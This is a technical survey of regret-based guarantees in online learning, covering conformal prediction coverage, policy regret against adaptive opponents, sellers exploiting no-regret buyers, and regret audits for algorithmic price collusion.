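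Gibbs and Candès tested the method at a 90% target on the volatility of 12 stocks. They plot four on which a non-adaptive method clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and report that the adaptive method did well on all 12. They also replayed the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting in order of time zone. The non-adaptive method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. At their step size of 0.005, the theorem alone would allow coverage over 3,000 counties to miss the target by six percentage points, so the experiments provide evidence beyond what the theorem guarantees.

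### Vanishing regret with zero coverage

Let the true score be 1 in every round, and let the learner set $b_t = 1 - 1/\sqrt t$. The best fixed threshold is 1, which has no loss. The learner's threshold is too low by $1/\sqrt t$, so with $q = 0.9$ its regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{0.9}{\sqrt t} \;\le\; 1.8\sqrt T.$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ this is at most 180, or 0.018 per round, and the average tends to zero as $T$ grows. Yet every threshold is below 1, so every set misses the truth and coverage is 0%. Pinball loss depends on how far the threshold is from the score, whereas coverage depends only on whether the threshold is below the score.

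Other thresholds on the same 10,000 scores show how little the two measures have to do with each other here:

| Threshold | Average regret | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - 1/\sqrt t$ | 0.018 | 0% |
| $1 + 1/\sqrt t$ | 0.002 | 100% |
| 1 in every round | 0 | 100% |
| Gradient descent from 0, $\eta = 0.05$ | 0.003 | 89.8% |

Gradient descent with a constant step settles into a cycle of covering nine outcomes and missing one. Its average regret never falls below about 0.002 because the threshold keeps moving. After about 640,000 rounds, the learner that never covers anything has lower regret.

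The example above is one sequence of thresholds with low regret on one stream of data, but a no-regret learner, which must have low regret on any data, can have the same defect. If such a learner's thresholds always lie between 0 and 1, we can subtract $1/\sqrt t$ from its threshold in each round $t$. Moving the threshold by some amount changes the pinball loss by at most 0.9 times that amount, so the subtraction adds at most $1.8\sqrt T$ to the total loss over $T$ rounds, whatever the scores. The original regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the new regret does too. But when every score is 1, the altered learner never covers the truth, because its threshold is always below 1.

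### When low regret does imply coverage

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) prove in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that low regret does imply coverage near $q$ if the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the learner sets its threshold without seeing any features of the case (the "context"), and the distribution is smooth. A distribution is smooth here if no short interval of scores holds too much or too little of the probability. Scores that always equal 1 violate this condition, even though they are independent draws from one distribution.

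Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 show how the proof works. With such scores, a threshold that is off by $\delta$ changes coverage by $\delta$ and raises the expected loss by $\delta^2/2$. The learner chooses its threshold before the score is drawn and without any information about it, so it cannot offset a bad threshold by timing its choices to match the scores. An average regret of $r$ therefore limits the expected coverage error to $\sqrt{2r}$. The learner that subtracts $1/\sqrt t$ from the right threshold loses only about two percentage points of coverage on such data, but loses all of it when the scores are constant.

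Even under these premises, low regret gives only a weak bound on coverage error. An average regret of 0.018 is compatible with a coverage error of 19 points. With a hundred times as many rounds, a regret bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ falls to 0.0018, which still allows an error of 6 points.

Without independent draws, even a learner with negative regret can miss its promised coverage. In an example from Ramalingam and colleagues with a 50% target, the true score alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the learner's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is always 0.1 too low, so the learner misses every time, with an average loss of 0.05. The best fixed threshold has an average loss of 0.125, because no single number is close to both scores. At a 90% target, a learner that alternates between 0.49 and 0.99 also misses every time, with an average loss of 0.009 against 0.025 for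 the best fixed threshold. In both cases, the learner has lower loss despite its misses because it follows the alternation, which no fixed threshold can do.

A learner that sees features of each case can also have low regret and miss its target coverage, even when the cases are independent draws. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, arriving in random order, and the score is always 0.5 for the first type and always 1 for the second. A learner that sees the type can set a threshold of 0.4 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and at a 50% target it again has negative expected regret and zero coverage. This matters in practice because most useful forecasting systems use features of the case.

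### Swap regret and calibrated thresholds

Swap regret compares the learner with every rule that replaces each option it used with another, so it can be high even when the learner beats every fixed option. In the alternating example with a 50% target, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 eliminates all loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's external regret is −750 and its swap regret is 500.

Ramalingam and colleagues show that low swap regret corresponds to a stronger form of coverage, threshold-calibrated coverage, which requires the sets to cover the truth at rate $q$ both overall and among the rounds in which the learner used any particular threshold. For example, swap regret on the rounds with a threshold of 0.4 is small only if no other fixed threshold would have had a much lower pinball loss on those rounds. The threshold with the lowest loss is the $q$-quantile of the scores in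 those rounds, which covers the truth in a share $q$ of them. Conversely, threshold-calibrated coverage implies low swap regret. Both directions hold for arbitrary sequences and for learners that use context.

The match requires smooth scores within each group of rounds. When every score is 1 and the learner sets the threshold to $1-1/\sqrt t$, replacing every threshold with 1 lowers the total loss by at most 180, so average swap regret also vanishes while coverage stays at zero. The theorem's smoothness assumption excludes this case. The theorem also considers thresholds on a fixed grid, and its bound includes a term that shrinks with a finer grid and more evenly spread scores, but not with more rounds. The bound is almost uninformative for a threshold that the learner used only a few times.

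### Gradient equilibrium

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose dropping regret as the route to coverage and aiming at the slopes directly. A sequence of parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the losses tends to zero:

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_t) \to 0,$$

where $g_t(\theta_t)$ is the slope of the round's loss at the parameter the learner used. For pinball loss, the average slope equals coverage minus $q$, so gradient equilibrium is exactly the promise of long-run coverage. For squared error, it means that the predictions are unbiased, neither too high nor too low on average.

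Vanishing regret doesn't imply that the average slope goes to zero, nor does the reverse hold. The thresholds $1-1/\sqrt t$ have vanishing regret but an average slope of −0.9. In the table's example, gradient descent with a constant step brings the average slope to zero, but its regret doesn't vanish.

Zero regret under a smooth loss does not rule out large bias either. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for any sequence of outcomes with standard deviation $s$, there are predictions with zero regret under squared error and a bias of at least $s$ (their Proposition 1). For example, predictions that overshoot every outcome by exactly $s$ have an average squared error of $s^2$, the same as the best constant guess, the mean. If hospital stays have a standard deviation of five days, forecasts that are five days too long for every patient have zero regret. Making such forecasts requires knowing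 the outcomes, so the proposition shows what the definition of regret permits rather than describing a likely algorithm.

The team tested the alternative on Boston hospital data covering more than 40,000 intensive-care patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. A standard gradient-boosted tree model predicted each patient's length of stay on admission. A second layer added a running correction, which changed after each case by a small fraction of the latest error, called the step size. At a step size of 0.01, a forecast five days short raises the next correction by 0.05 days. Many of the experiments used step sizes of 0 (no correction), 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The correction drove the average bias to zero, and a version with separate corrections for ethnicity and marital status did so within every group. Average loss stayed essentially the same at every step size, so anyone who monitored only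 loss or regret would have seen almost no difference between the biased and corrected forecasts.

Their other main test used Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The Elo system gives each model a rating and adjusts both ratings after every vote. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this update is also gradient descent. In equilibrium, each model's average predicted chance of winning matches its actual win rate, so the bias, which is the gap between the two, is zero. Their basic theorem requires the ratings to grow more slowly than the number of votes. They did not prove this for the standard update, but the bias did go to zero in the data. The largest step size removed bias fastest but had the highest loss, and the next largest was a much better compromise. Adding a penalty of strength 0.001 to keep the ratings small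 left a small permanent bias.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that gradient descent with steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt t$ can achieve both low regret and the promised coverage, though it converges to equilibrium more slowly. An operator still has to check each property separately, because proving one does not prove the other.

### Linearized regret

Work from 2026 brings regret back by strengthening it. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, use linearized regret, which replaces each loss by the straight line that touches it at the learner's threshold. Against a comparator $u$ it is

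$$\text{LinRegret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,(b_t - u).$$

Pinball loss never falls below such a line, so linearized regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. The two differ when the comparator and the learner's threshold are on opposite sides of the score. In the zero-coverage example, the learner's ordinary regret against a threshold of 1.1 is about 79 over 10,000 rounds, because 1.1 is too high and also incurs loss. The line has no kink at the score, so the loss along it keeps falling as the threshold rises, and linearized regret is about 1,079. Linearized regret grows in proportion to $T$, which reveals the coverage failure.

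The general argument is short. Write $G$ for the sum of the slopes, which is $T$ times the coverage error, and suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues show that $-g_t b_t$ is never more than $q s_t$, so $\sum g_t b_t$ is at least $-qT$. Now choose a comparator of size $U$ whose sign is opposite to that of $G$. If linearized regret against it is at most $F(U)$, rearranging gives

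$$|\text{coverage} - q| \;\le\; \frac{F(U)}{U\,T} + \frac{q}{U}.$$

If $F(U)$ is of order $U\sqrt T$, setting $U = \sqrt T$ makes the whole error of order $1/\sqrt T$. The only assumption needed about the distribution of scores is their range, and the full theorem allows the scores to grow polynomially over time.

The argument needs comparators that are enormous thresholds, positive and negative, even though nobody would use them. Against comparators between 0 and 1, the zero-coverage learner's linearized regret is at most 180, so a bound restricted to sensible thresholds would not rule out this learner. Liu and colleagues thus do not refute the counterexamples, as they acknowledge in working through the mirror-image case $1+1/\sqrt t$. A certificate of coverage must state more than "sublinear regret". A bound on linearized regret against all thresholds is enough to prove coverage, and such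 bounds already exist for several standard algorithms.

The paper's own algorithm, UP-OCP, treats the choice of threshold as a betting problem and needs no step size. For scores between 0 and 1 and a 90% target, the paper's theorem guarantees a coverage error of at most about 1.7 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. This bound is looser than the 0.2 percentage points for gradient descent with $\eta = 0.05$, but the operator can set up UP-OCP without knowing the range of the scores.

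A regret bound can also guarantee coverage if the loss is designed around coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) defines a reward that is zero whenever the set misses and never exceeds 1, so the total reward cannot exceed the number of rounds covered. Regret of at most $N$ on that reward over $T$ rounds implies coverage of at least the target minus $N/T$. With a 90% target, a regret of 180 over 10,000 rounds implies coverage of at least 88.2%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) also builds misses and set size into its loss, but it needs a further condition on the design before sublinear regret yields coverage.

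### Coverage without information

Average coverage is also a weak guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the data and outputs only infinite and empty sets. For a 90% target, it outputs the infinite set, which contains every possible outcome, in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. Its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each ten-round cycle, whatever the data.

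Something similar happens with real methods. On American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018, with a 95% target, an adaptive method called DtACI reached 95.6% coverage, but at least a tenth of its sets were infinite. UP-OCP reached 93.2% with only finite sets. A third method, KT, reached 92.0% and at one point missed 15 days in a row, while UP-OCP never missed more than four in a row.

Regret is useful here because it penalises width. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner that uses a threshold of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise has 90% coverage and an average pinball loss of 0.09. A constant threshold of 0.9 gives the same coverage with half the loss, so the first learner's regret does not vanish. Liu and colleagues prove that when scores are independent draws from a suitably spread-out distribution, low regret brings the average threshold to the right value. Threshold-calibrated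 coverage also rules out the first learner, because that learner's coverage is 100% when the threshold is 1 and 0% when it is 0.

Holding long-run average coverage too close to its target can make individual sets worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, compare online methods with an ideal predictor that has exactly 90% coverage in every round. On independent data, the ideal predictor's number of misses over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 30 from chance alone. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.05$ keeps the number within 21 of the target however long it runs, but only by widening and narrowing its sets in response to random variation in the misses. Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can hold the average coverage error to order $1/\sqrt T$ on every sequence and still match the ideal predictor, on independent data, as closely as ordinary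 conformal prediction does. Any guarantee that the average error shrinks faster than that forces larger coverage errors in individual rounds.

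## Automated bidders, whose opponents react to them

Auction prices can depend on earlier bids, because sellers and rival bidders may respond to them, whereas the length of a patient's hospital stay does not depend on the range a forecaster gave for it. Ordinary regret does not account for such responses, because it is calculated by scoring every alternative on the events that followed from the learner's own choices. A learner can therefore have no regret because its own behaviour has made every alternative look bad.

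### Tit-for-tat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. In each round two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the learner's losses are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| Learner defects | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects loses nothing in the first round and 2 in every later one, or 19,998 over 10,000 rounds. Regret compares this with the loss from always cooperating against the same opponent moves, one cooperation and 9,999 defections. That loss is 29,998, so defection is the best fixed action and the regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the learner would have lost only 10,000.

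Whatever the opponent does in a round, the learner loses exactly 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so its regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, $c$. But the opponent answers each defection by defecting in the next round, which adds 2 to the learner's loss in that round. The total loss over $T$ rounds is therefore $2T - c$, or 2 less if the learner defects in the last round, so lower regret means higher loss. For its average regret to vanish, any learner must defect in almost every round, and its loss then approaches 2 a round. Requiring low swap regret doesn't help, because swap regret also equals $c$. Replacing cooperation with defection is the only swap that lowers loss when the opponent's moves are held fixed.

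### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the comparator too. They write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t$ of all the learner's actions so far, $X_1, \dots, X_t$. Policy regret against the best constant action is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

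Ordinary regret uses $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, so the opponent has seen the learner's real history and only the current action changes. Ordinary regret and policy regret agree when the opponent ignores the learner. They differ greatly against tit-for-tat, where the learner that always defects has a policy regret of 9,998. In that game the two regrets always add up to $T$ or $T-2$, so no learner can bring both average regrets to zero.

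Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce ordinary regret either by lowering its own loss or by raising the losses of its comparators. Suppose the opponent responds to a certain action by giving every action the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever has almost no regret, because from the second round on every comparator loses as much as it does.

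Low policy regret would be a better guarantee, but no algorithm can provide it against every opponent. A learner with ten options must choose at least one of them, say $y$, with probability 0.1 or more in the first round. The opponent sets all losses from the second round onwards to 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is then at least about 1,000, whatever it does after the first round, while always choosing any other option would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all ten options have the same loss in every round.

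Less extreme opponents can also make particular algorithms perform badly. An opponent can simulate EXP3, the version of Hedge for bandit feedback, and give each option a loss equal to its current probability. This pushes the probabilities towards equality, and with $k$ options the learner loses about $1/k$ a round. If the learner had always chosen the same option, its average loss would have tended to zero.

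### Opponents with short memories

A guarantee becomes possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last $m$ actions. Tit-for-tat has $m = 1$. The method of Arora and colleagues turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the rounds into batches of length $\tau$, longer than $m$.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the bandit algorithm for an action and play it throughout the batch.
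3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm one number, the average loss over the batch.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as if the learner had always played the current action. If the original algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch, but they give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. When $R(J)$ grows as $J^q$, the best batch length gives policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For a choice among $k$ options, $q$ is one half, so the rate is $T^{2/3}$.

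Against tit-for-tat, a learner that uses batches of ten has an average loss near 1 when it cooperates and near 2 when it defects, so it can learn that cooperation is better. The bound for EXP3 that Arora and colleagues quote limits its expected loss to at most 1.60 a round after 10,000 rounds, or 1.13 after a million rounds with batches of 47. To achieve this, the learner must incur ordinary regret of at least 0.87 a round.

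The guarantee depends on the opponent's memory being shorter than a batch. The regret bound doesn't show that this is true, so someone who deploys a bidding program has to judge it from knowledge of the market.

### Conflict between the two measures

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that policy regret can conflict with ordinary regret whenever the opponent remembers two or more rounds. In their construction, the learner's payoff depends on its last two actions. If they were the same, it earns ½ for playing that action again and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing. Repeating one action forever earns ½ a round, which is the best achievable, but it also has ordinary regret of ½ a round, because a different action would have earned 1 every round if the history had stayed the same. A learner can have low ordinary regret in this game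 only by earning almost nothing.

They also show that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the other player's last few moves barely changes what the algorithm does next. Hedge and EXP3 are stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because a single move can reverse its behaviour. The theorem's version of policy regret changes only the last $m$ actions before each round, so the result doesn't cover slow reactions that build up over thousands of rounds.

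$T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for bandit problems in general, by a lower bound that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues credit to Ofer Dekel and others (2014). Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, under stronger assumptions. The learner plays repeated episodes in a world it only partly observes. The result assumes that the rules of that world and the opponent's way of reacting stay fixed, that the opponent remembers a limited number of episodes, and that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the reaction. The learner's observations must also be informative enough to tell different worlds apart.

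Arora's algorithm estimates both the world and the opponent's reactions. It picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It then keeps that policy for a stretch of episodes so that the opponent's response can settle, stopping early if new data contradict the model. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $T$. The bound covers policy regret, and according to the paper, external regret is inadequate for opponents who adapt.

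The distinction matters in detecting money laundering. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models launderers who see which transfers the authorities have frozen and respond by splitting payments, switching routes or replacing accounts. A rule that freezes every large transfer might look excellent on a replay of last year's transfers, but launderers who faced that rule would have sent smaller ones. The paper cites the 2012 work on adaptive opponents, but its launderers can react to the whole history of freezes, and the mini-batch guarantee covers only opponents who forget. To apply the guarantee, a bank would need evidence that launderers respond mainly to recent enforcement.

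### Selling to a buyer that has no regret

Many advertisers use software to bid for space beside search results. When an advertiser is the only bidder for a phrase, such as the name of its own new company, its opponent is the search engine, which sets the minimum price and rarely publishes its formula for doing so. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) examines how much a seller could earn if it knew the buyer was using a standard no-regret algorithm.

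Their answer depends on a property that most such algorithms share. A learner is mean-based if, whenever one option's total reward so far trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, it chooses the trailing option with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge and EXP3 are both mean-based. Because they go by totals, they continue to favor an option well after it has turned bad if it was very good for a long time before.

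In the paper's main example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random. It is ¼ in half of the rounds, ½ in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, which averages to ½. The best fixed price earns the seller ¼ a round on average, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds. The buyer runs a separate copy of its learner for each value.

The seller can do better by accepting only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 1 gets the item, which is free for the first 6,000 rounds and costs 1 after that, while a bid of 0 gets nothing. All three copies learn to bid 1 while the item is free, and each keeps doing so until it has lost its accumulated gain. The copy with value ¼ gains ¼ a round and then loses ¾ a round, so its gain is gone after round 8,000. The copy with value ½ doesn't use up its gain until the end. Ignoring small delays in learning, the result is as follows.

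| Value of the item | Items won free | Items won at price 1 | Total value received | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The seller earns 4,000 instead of 3,000, and no copy has any regret. At a value of ¼ or ½, neither fixed bid would have made a profit over the whole period. At a value of 1, the copy bid 1 throughout, which was the best fixed bid.

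With more options, the seller can collect nearly all of the buyer's total value. One version of the scheme, designed to collect at least 90% of it, uses 59 options, all of which allow a price of up to 1.

1. The first option gives the item away for the first 5% of the rounds, then charges 1 for it until the end.
2. The second option gives nothing until the first begins to charge. It then gives the item away for 5% of the remaining rounds and charges 1 afterwards.
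3. Each later option follows the same pattern, and its free period starts when the previous option's free period ends.

In an example with 10,000 rounds, a buyer values every item at ½. The first option is free for 500 rounds, which builds up a gain of 250. It then starts charging, and its total falls by ½ a round. The second option becomes free at the same time, and its total rises by ½ a round. The totals are equal after 250 rounds, at 125 each. Until then the buyer keeps choosing the first option and pays 1 every round. It then switches to the second option, which stays free for another 225 rounds before it begins to charge and the cycle repeats.

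For each free period, a buyer with value $v$ pays in $v$ times as many rounds, so it pays a price of 1 in roughly a share $v$ of all rounds. Its total payment is almost exactly what the items are worth to it. The seller doesn't need to know $v$, and the same schedule works for any mixture of values. In the example, the buyer pays about 4,750 for items whose total value over all the rounds is 5,000. Yet its average regret vanishes, because each option charges for 95% of the rounds after it opens, so choosing any one option throughout would have lost money. The best fixed choice is not to bid, which earns zero, and the buyer does about as well.

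Policy regret does not detect this scheme either. The seller fixes every price before the first round and never reacts to a bid, so policy regret and ordinary regret are the same. The seller did react to the buyer's choice of algorithm, but neither measure accounts for how the seller would have treated a different algorithm.

Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay twice what an item is worth looks absurd only to someone who knows the price schedule. A bidder who sees a run of high prices can't tell whether they will last.

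The full scheme requires the buyer to consider bids above its value, which makes no sense in the usual first-price and second-price formats. If mean-based buyers never overbid, the seller does best with an ordinary pay-your-bid auction whose minimum price falls over time. In the main example this can earn at least 3,500, compared with 3,000 from a fixed price. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full-value result to several mean-based buyers whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The extension was not simple, because a seller who gives items away among several buyers may not give them to the buyer who values them most.

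### Protection from swap regret

Buyers can protect themselves by having no regret about a wider set of alternatives. In the main example, the copy with value ½ would have gained 500 by imitating the copy with value ¼, which stopped bidding after round 8,000. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that includes such imitation among each copy's options, so that a buyer has no regret about not acting as if its value were lower. Such a buyer would also gain nothing by understating its value in a one-round auction, and under that condition the best fixed price is optimal for the seller. The seller can then earn no more than that price would bring, apart from an amount whose average per round goes to zero.

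*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) generalises the question from auctions to any finite two-player game. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy in advance when the other player then responds as well as possible. Under mild conditions, a player who knows that the opponent is a no-regret learner can always earn almost this much by playing the committed strategy in every round. Whether the player can earn more depends on which no-regret algorithm the opponent uses.

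A game in which the learner has three actions shows how. Each cell lists the manipulator's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the manipulator plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The learner settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 50. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead lasts only 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is about −5,000, so the learner plays Right for the last 4,950 rounds. The manipulator earns 2 in each, for a total of 9,900. The learner's total is zero, the same as the best fixed action's, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is 4,950, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round where it played Right.

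Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret vanishes, no opponent can earn a long-run average payoff above the Stackelberg value. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. When swap regret is low, each group's action is close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in that group. The opponent could have committed to that average behaviour, so it cannot earn much more than the Stackelberg value in any group. Low external regret gives the same protection in constant-sum games, such as poker, and in games where the learner has only two actions.

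This protection has three limits. First, it can take many rounds to become useful, because even a small swap regret can allow a large gain. Hartline gives a game where a swap regret of 0.005 a round allows the manipulator to earn 0.5 a round above a Stackelberg value of zero. For a learner with two actions, the standard bound falls to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds. Second, low swap regret over actions isn't enough in games with private information, such as auctions where the buyer's value changes. Hartline cites 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues on the stronger conditions these games require. Third, the theorem limits what the manipulator gains, not what the learner loses. For example, always defecting against tit-for-tat has no swap regret but loses twice as much as cooperating.

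### Inferring advertisers' values from their bids

Economists have also assumed, rather than proved, that a bidder has low regret, and worked out from its bids what the bidder must want. The traditional method assumes that all bids form an equilibrium, which is implausible in markets where advertisers keep changing their bids. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) replaces that assumption with low regret and applies the method to data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions.

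Suppose a click is worth a fixed amount $v$ to an advertiser. For any alternative bid $b$, the analyst reruns the recorded auctions with $b$ in place of the real bids and finds the average change in clicks, $\Delta P(b)$, and in cost, $\Delta C(b)$. The advertiser's average regret is at most $\epsilon$ if, for every $b$,

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \epsilon.$$

Each alternative bid rules out some combinations of $v$ and $\epsilon$. If a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 5 cents more, an advertiser without regret values a click at no more than 250 cents. If a lower bid would have brought 0.03 fewer clicks and saved 4.5 cents, the value is at least 150 cents. Allowing a regret of 1 cent per auction widens the range from 150–250 cents to 117–300 cents. Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining combinations the rationalizable set. They prove that it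 is convex and that analysts can estimate it from a sample of auctions almost as fast as the equilibrium method estimates values.

In the Microsoft data, advertisers typically bid well below their estimated values, commonly by as much as 40%. Each account had some listings (pairs of a keyword and an advertisement) with tiny regret, consistent with the advertiser having found a good bid. A larger share of listings had regrets spread out far from zero, and the team interprets these advertisers as still learning. Among those listings, the ones with higher regret relative to value had bids slightly further below value. The low-regret assumption therefore fits only part of the market closely. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) plots the same kind of set for nine of the bidders who changed their bids most often in each of six markets.

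A single estimate requires a further assumption. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tries every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and selects the one that gives the bidder the least regret. Hartline's review describes later tests that support this family of methods. In experiments with human subjects, a version by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti predicted better than classical models, and a method by Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis predicted bids after a change in supply better than standard econometrics did.

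These estimates have the same weakness as ordinary regret, because the analyst's rerun holds the other bids and the auction rules fixed. Suppose an advertiser bids low because it expects the platform to raise its minimum price in response to high bids. In the rerun, a higher bid brings extra clicks at the old, low price, so the method would attribute the low bid to the advertiser not valuing clicks much, and would underestimate their value to it. To rule this out, an analyst needs evidence about how the platform sets its minimum prices, which the bids alone do not provide.

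## Pricing algorithms and regret as a test for collusion

Economists who estimate advertisers' values from their bids assume that the advertisers have low regret. A regulator could instead measure a seller's regret and treat low regret as proof of fair competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such an audit for companies that set prices by algorithm.

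The proposal addresses a gap in American antitrust law. Courts generally find collusion illegal only when competitors have expressly agreed to it. Tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high merely by anticipating one another's reactions, is legal, partly because a court can hardly order a company to ignore how its rivals will respond. The gap matters more when software sets prices, because some algorithms reach high prices in simulations without communicating.

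The audit uses records of the prices that the algorithm set in the real market. Regulators could inspect the software instead, but the code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They could also test the algorithm on artificial data, but a company might design it to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

A competitive price here means a price in an equilibrium of the one-round game. It can be above cost when the sellers' products differ.

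### Data, estimator and pass rule

In round $t$, a seller with a cost of $c$ per unit posts a price $p$, chosen from $k$ levels, and sells a quantity $x_t(p)$ between 0 and 1 that never increases with price. Its profit is $(p-c)\,x_t(p)$. The audit measures swap regret, which this literature calls calibrated regret. Colluding sellers each charge more than is best for them given the others' prices, and calibrated regret measures how much each could have gained by replacing its high price with a lower one.

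1. In every round the seller records the probability $\pi_t(p)$ that its algorithm gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold. For the posted price, the estimate is the quantity sold divided by that price's probability. For every other price it is zero.
3. For each pair of prices, the auditor computes the average gain from replacing one with the other. The estimated regret is the sum, over all prices, of the gain from the best replacement.
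4. The auditor repeats step 3 for every cost that the regulator considers plausible and keeps the lowest result, $\hat R$.
5. The seller passes if $\hat R + \delta \le 2r$, where $r$ is the target regret and $\delta$ is a margin of error.

Step 2 is the usual correction for bandit feedback. If the seller posts a price with 5% probability and that price would sell 0.4 units, the estimate is 8 in the rounds when the seller posts it and 0 in the others, so the estimate averages 0.4.

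If the least likely price has probability $\pi$ in every round and the highest price is $\bar p$, the margin at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

$$\delta = k\,\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ very probably passes, and a seller whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost very probably fails.

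"Enough data" is a demanding condition. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05 and 95% confidence, no seller can pass until $\delta$ falls to 0.1, because estimated regret cannot be negative. That takes 1.7 billion rounds if the least likely price has a probability of 1%. Even a seller that chose all its prices uniformly at random would need 20 million rounds.

The seller also has to experiment with prices. Hartline and colleagues show how to adapt a robust low-regret algorithm to do this by posting a random price in a small share of rounds. Giving each of ten prices at least a 1% chance of being posted uses a tenth of all rounds and can raise regret by as much as 0.1, which is the total the pass rule allows. Experimenting less adds less regret but requires more rounds.

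### Prices the seller never posts

The 2024 audit works only if every price has some chance of appearing in every round. Some sellers have innocent reasons not to comply, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00 or avoiding the number 13. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and tests pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the records.

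If a price had no chance of appearing, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as the next lower price that could have appeared, or the maximum of one unit if there was no such price. Since demand never rises with price, no other assumption consistent with the records could make the missing price look more profitable.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 3 always sells 0.5 units at a price of 5, for a profit of 1, and never posts 6. The auditor assumes that 6 would also have sold 0.5 units, for a profit of 1.5, so the seller's pessimistic regret is at least 0.5, even if nobody would have paid 6. But skipping 3.00 adds at most a cent to the regret of a shop that posts 2.99. The refinement therefore helps sellers that leave small gaps between their prices, while those that never try a substantially higher price still fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more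 lenient and still reliably catch high regret, because the worst case is consistent with the records.

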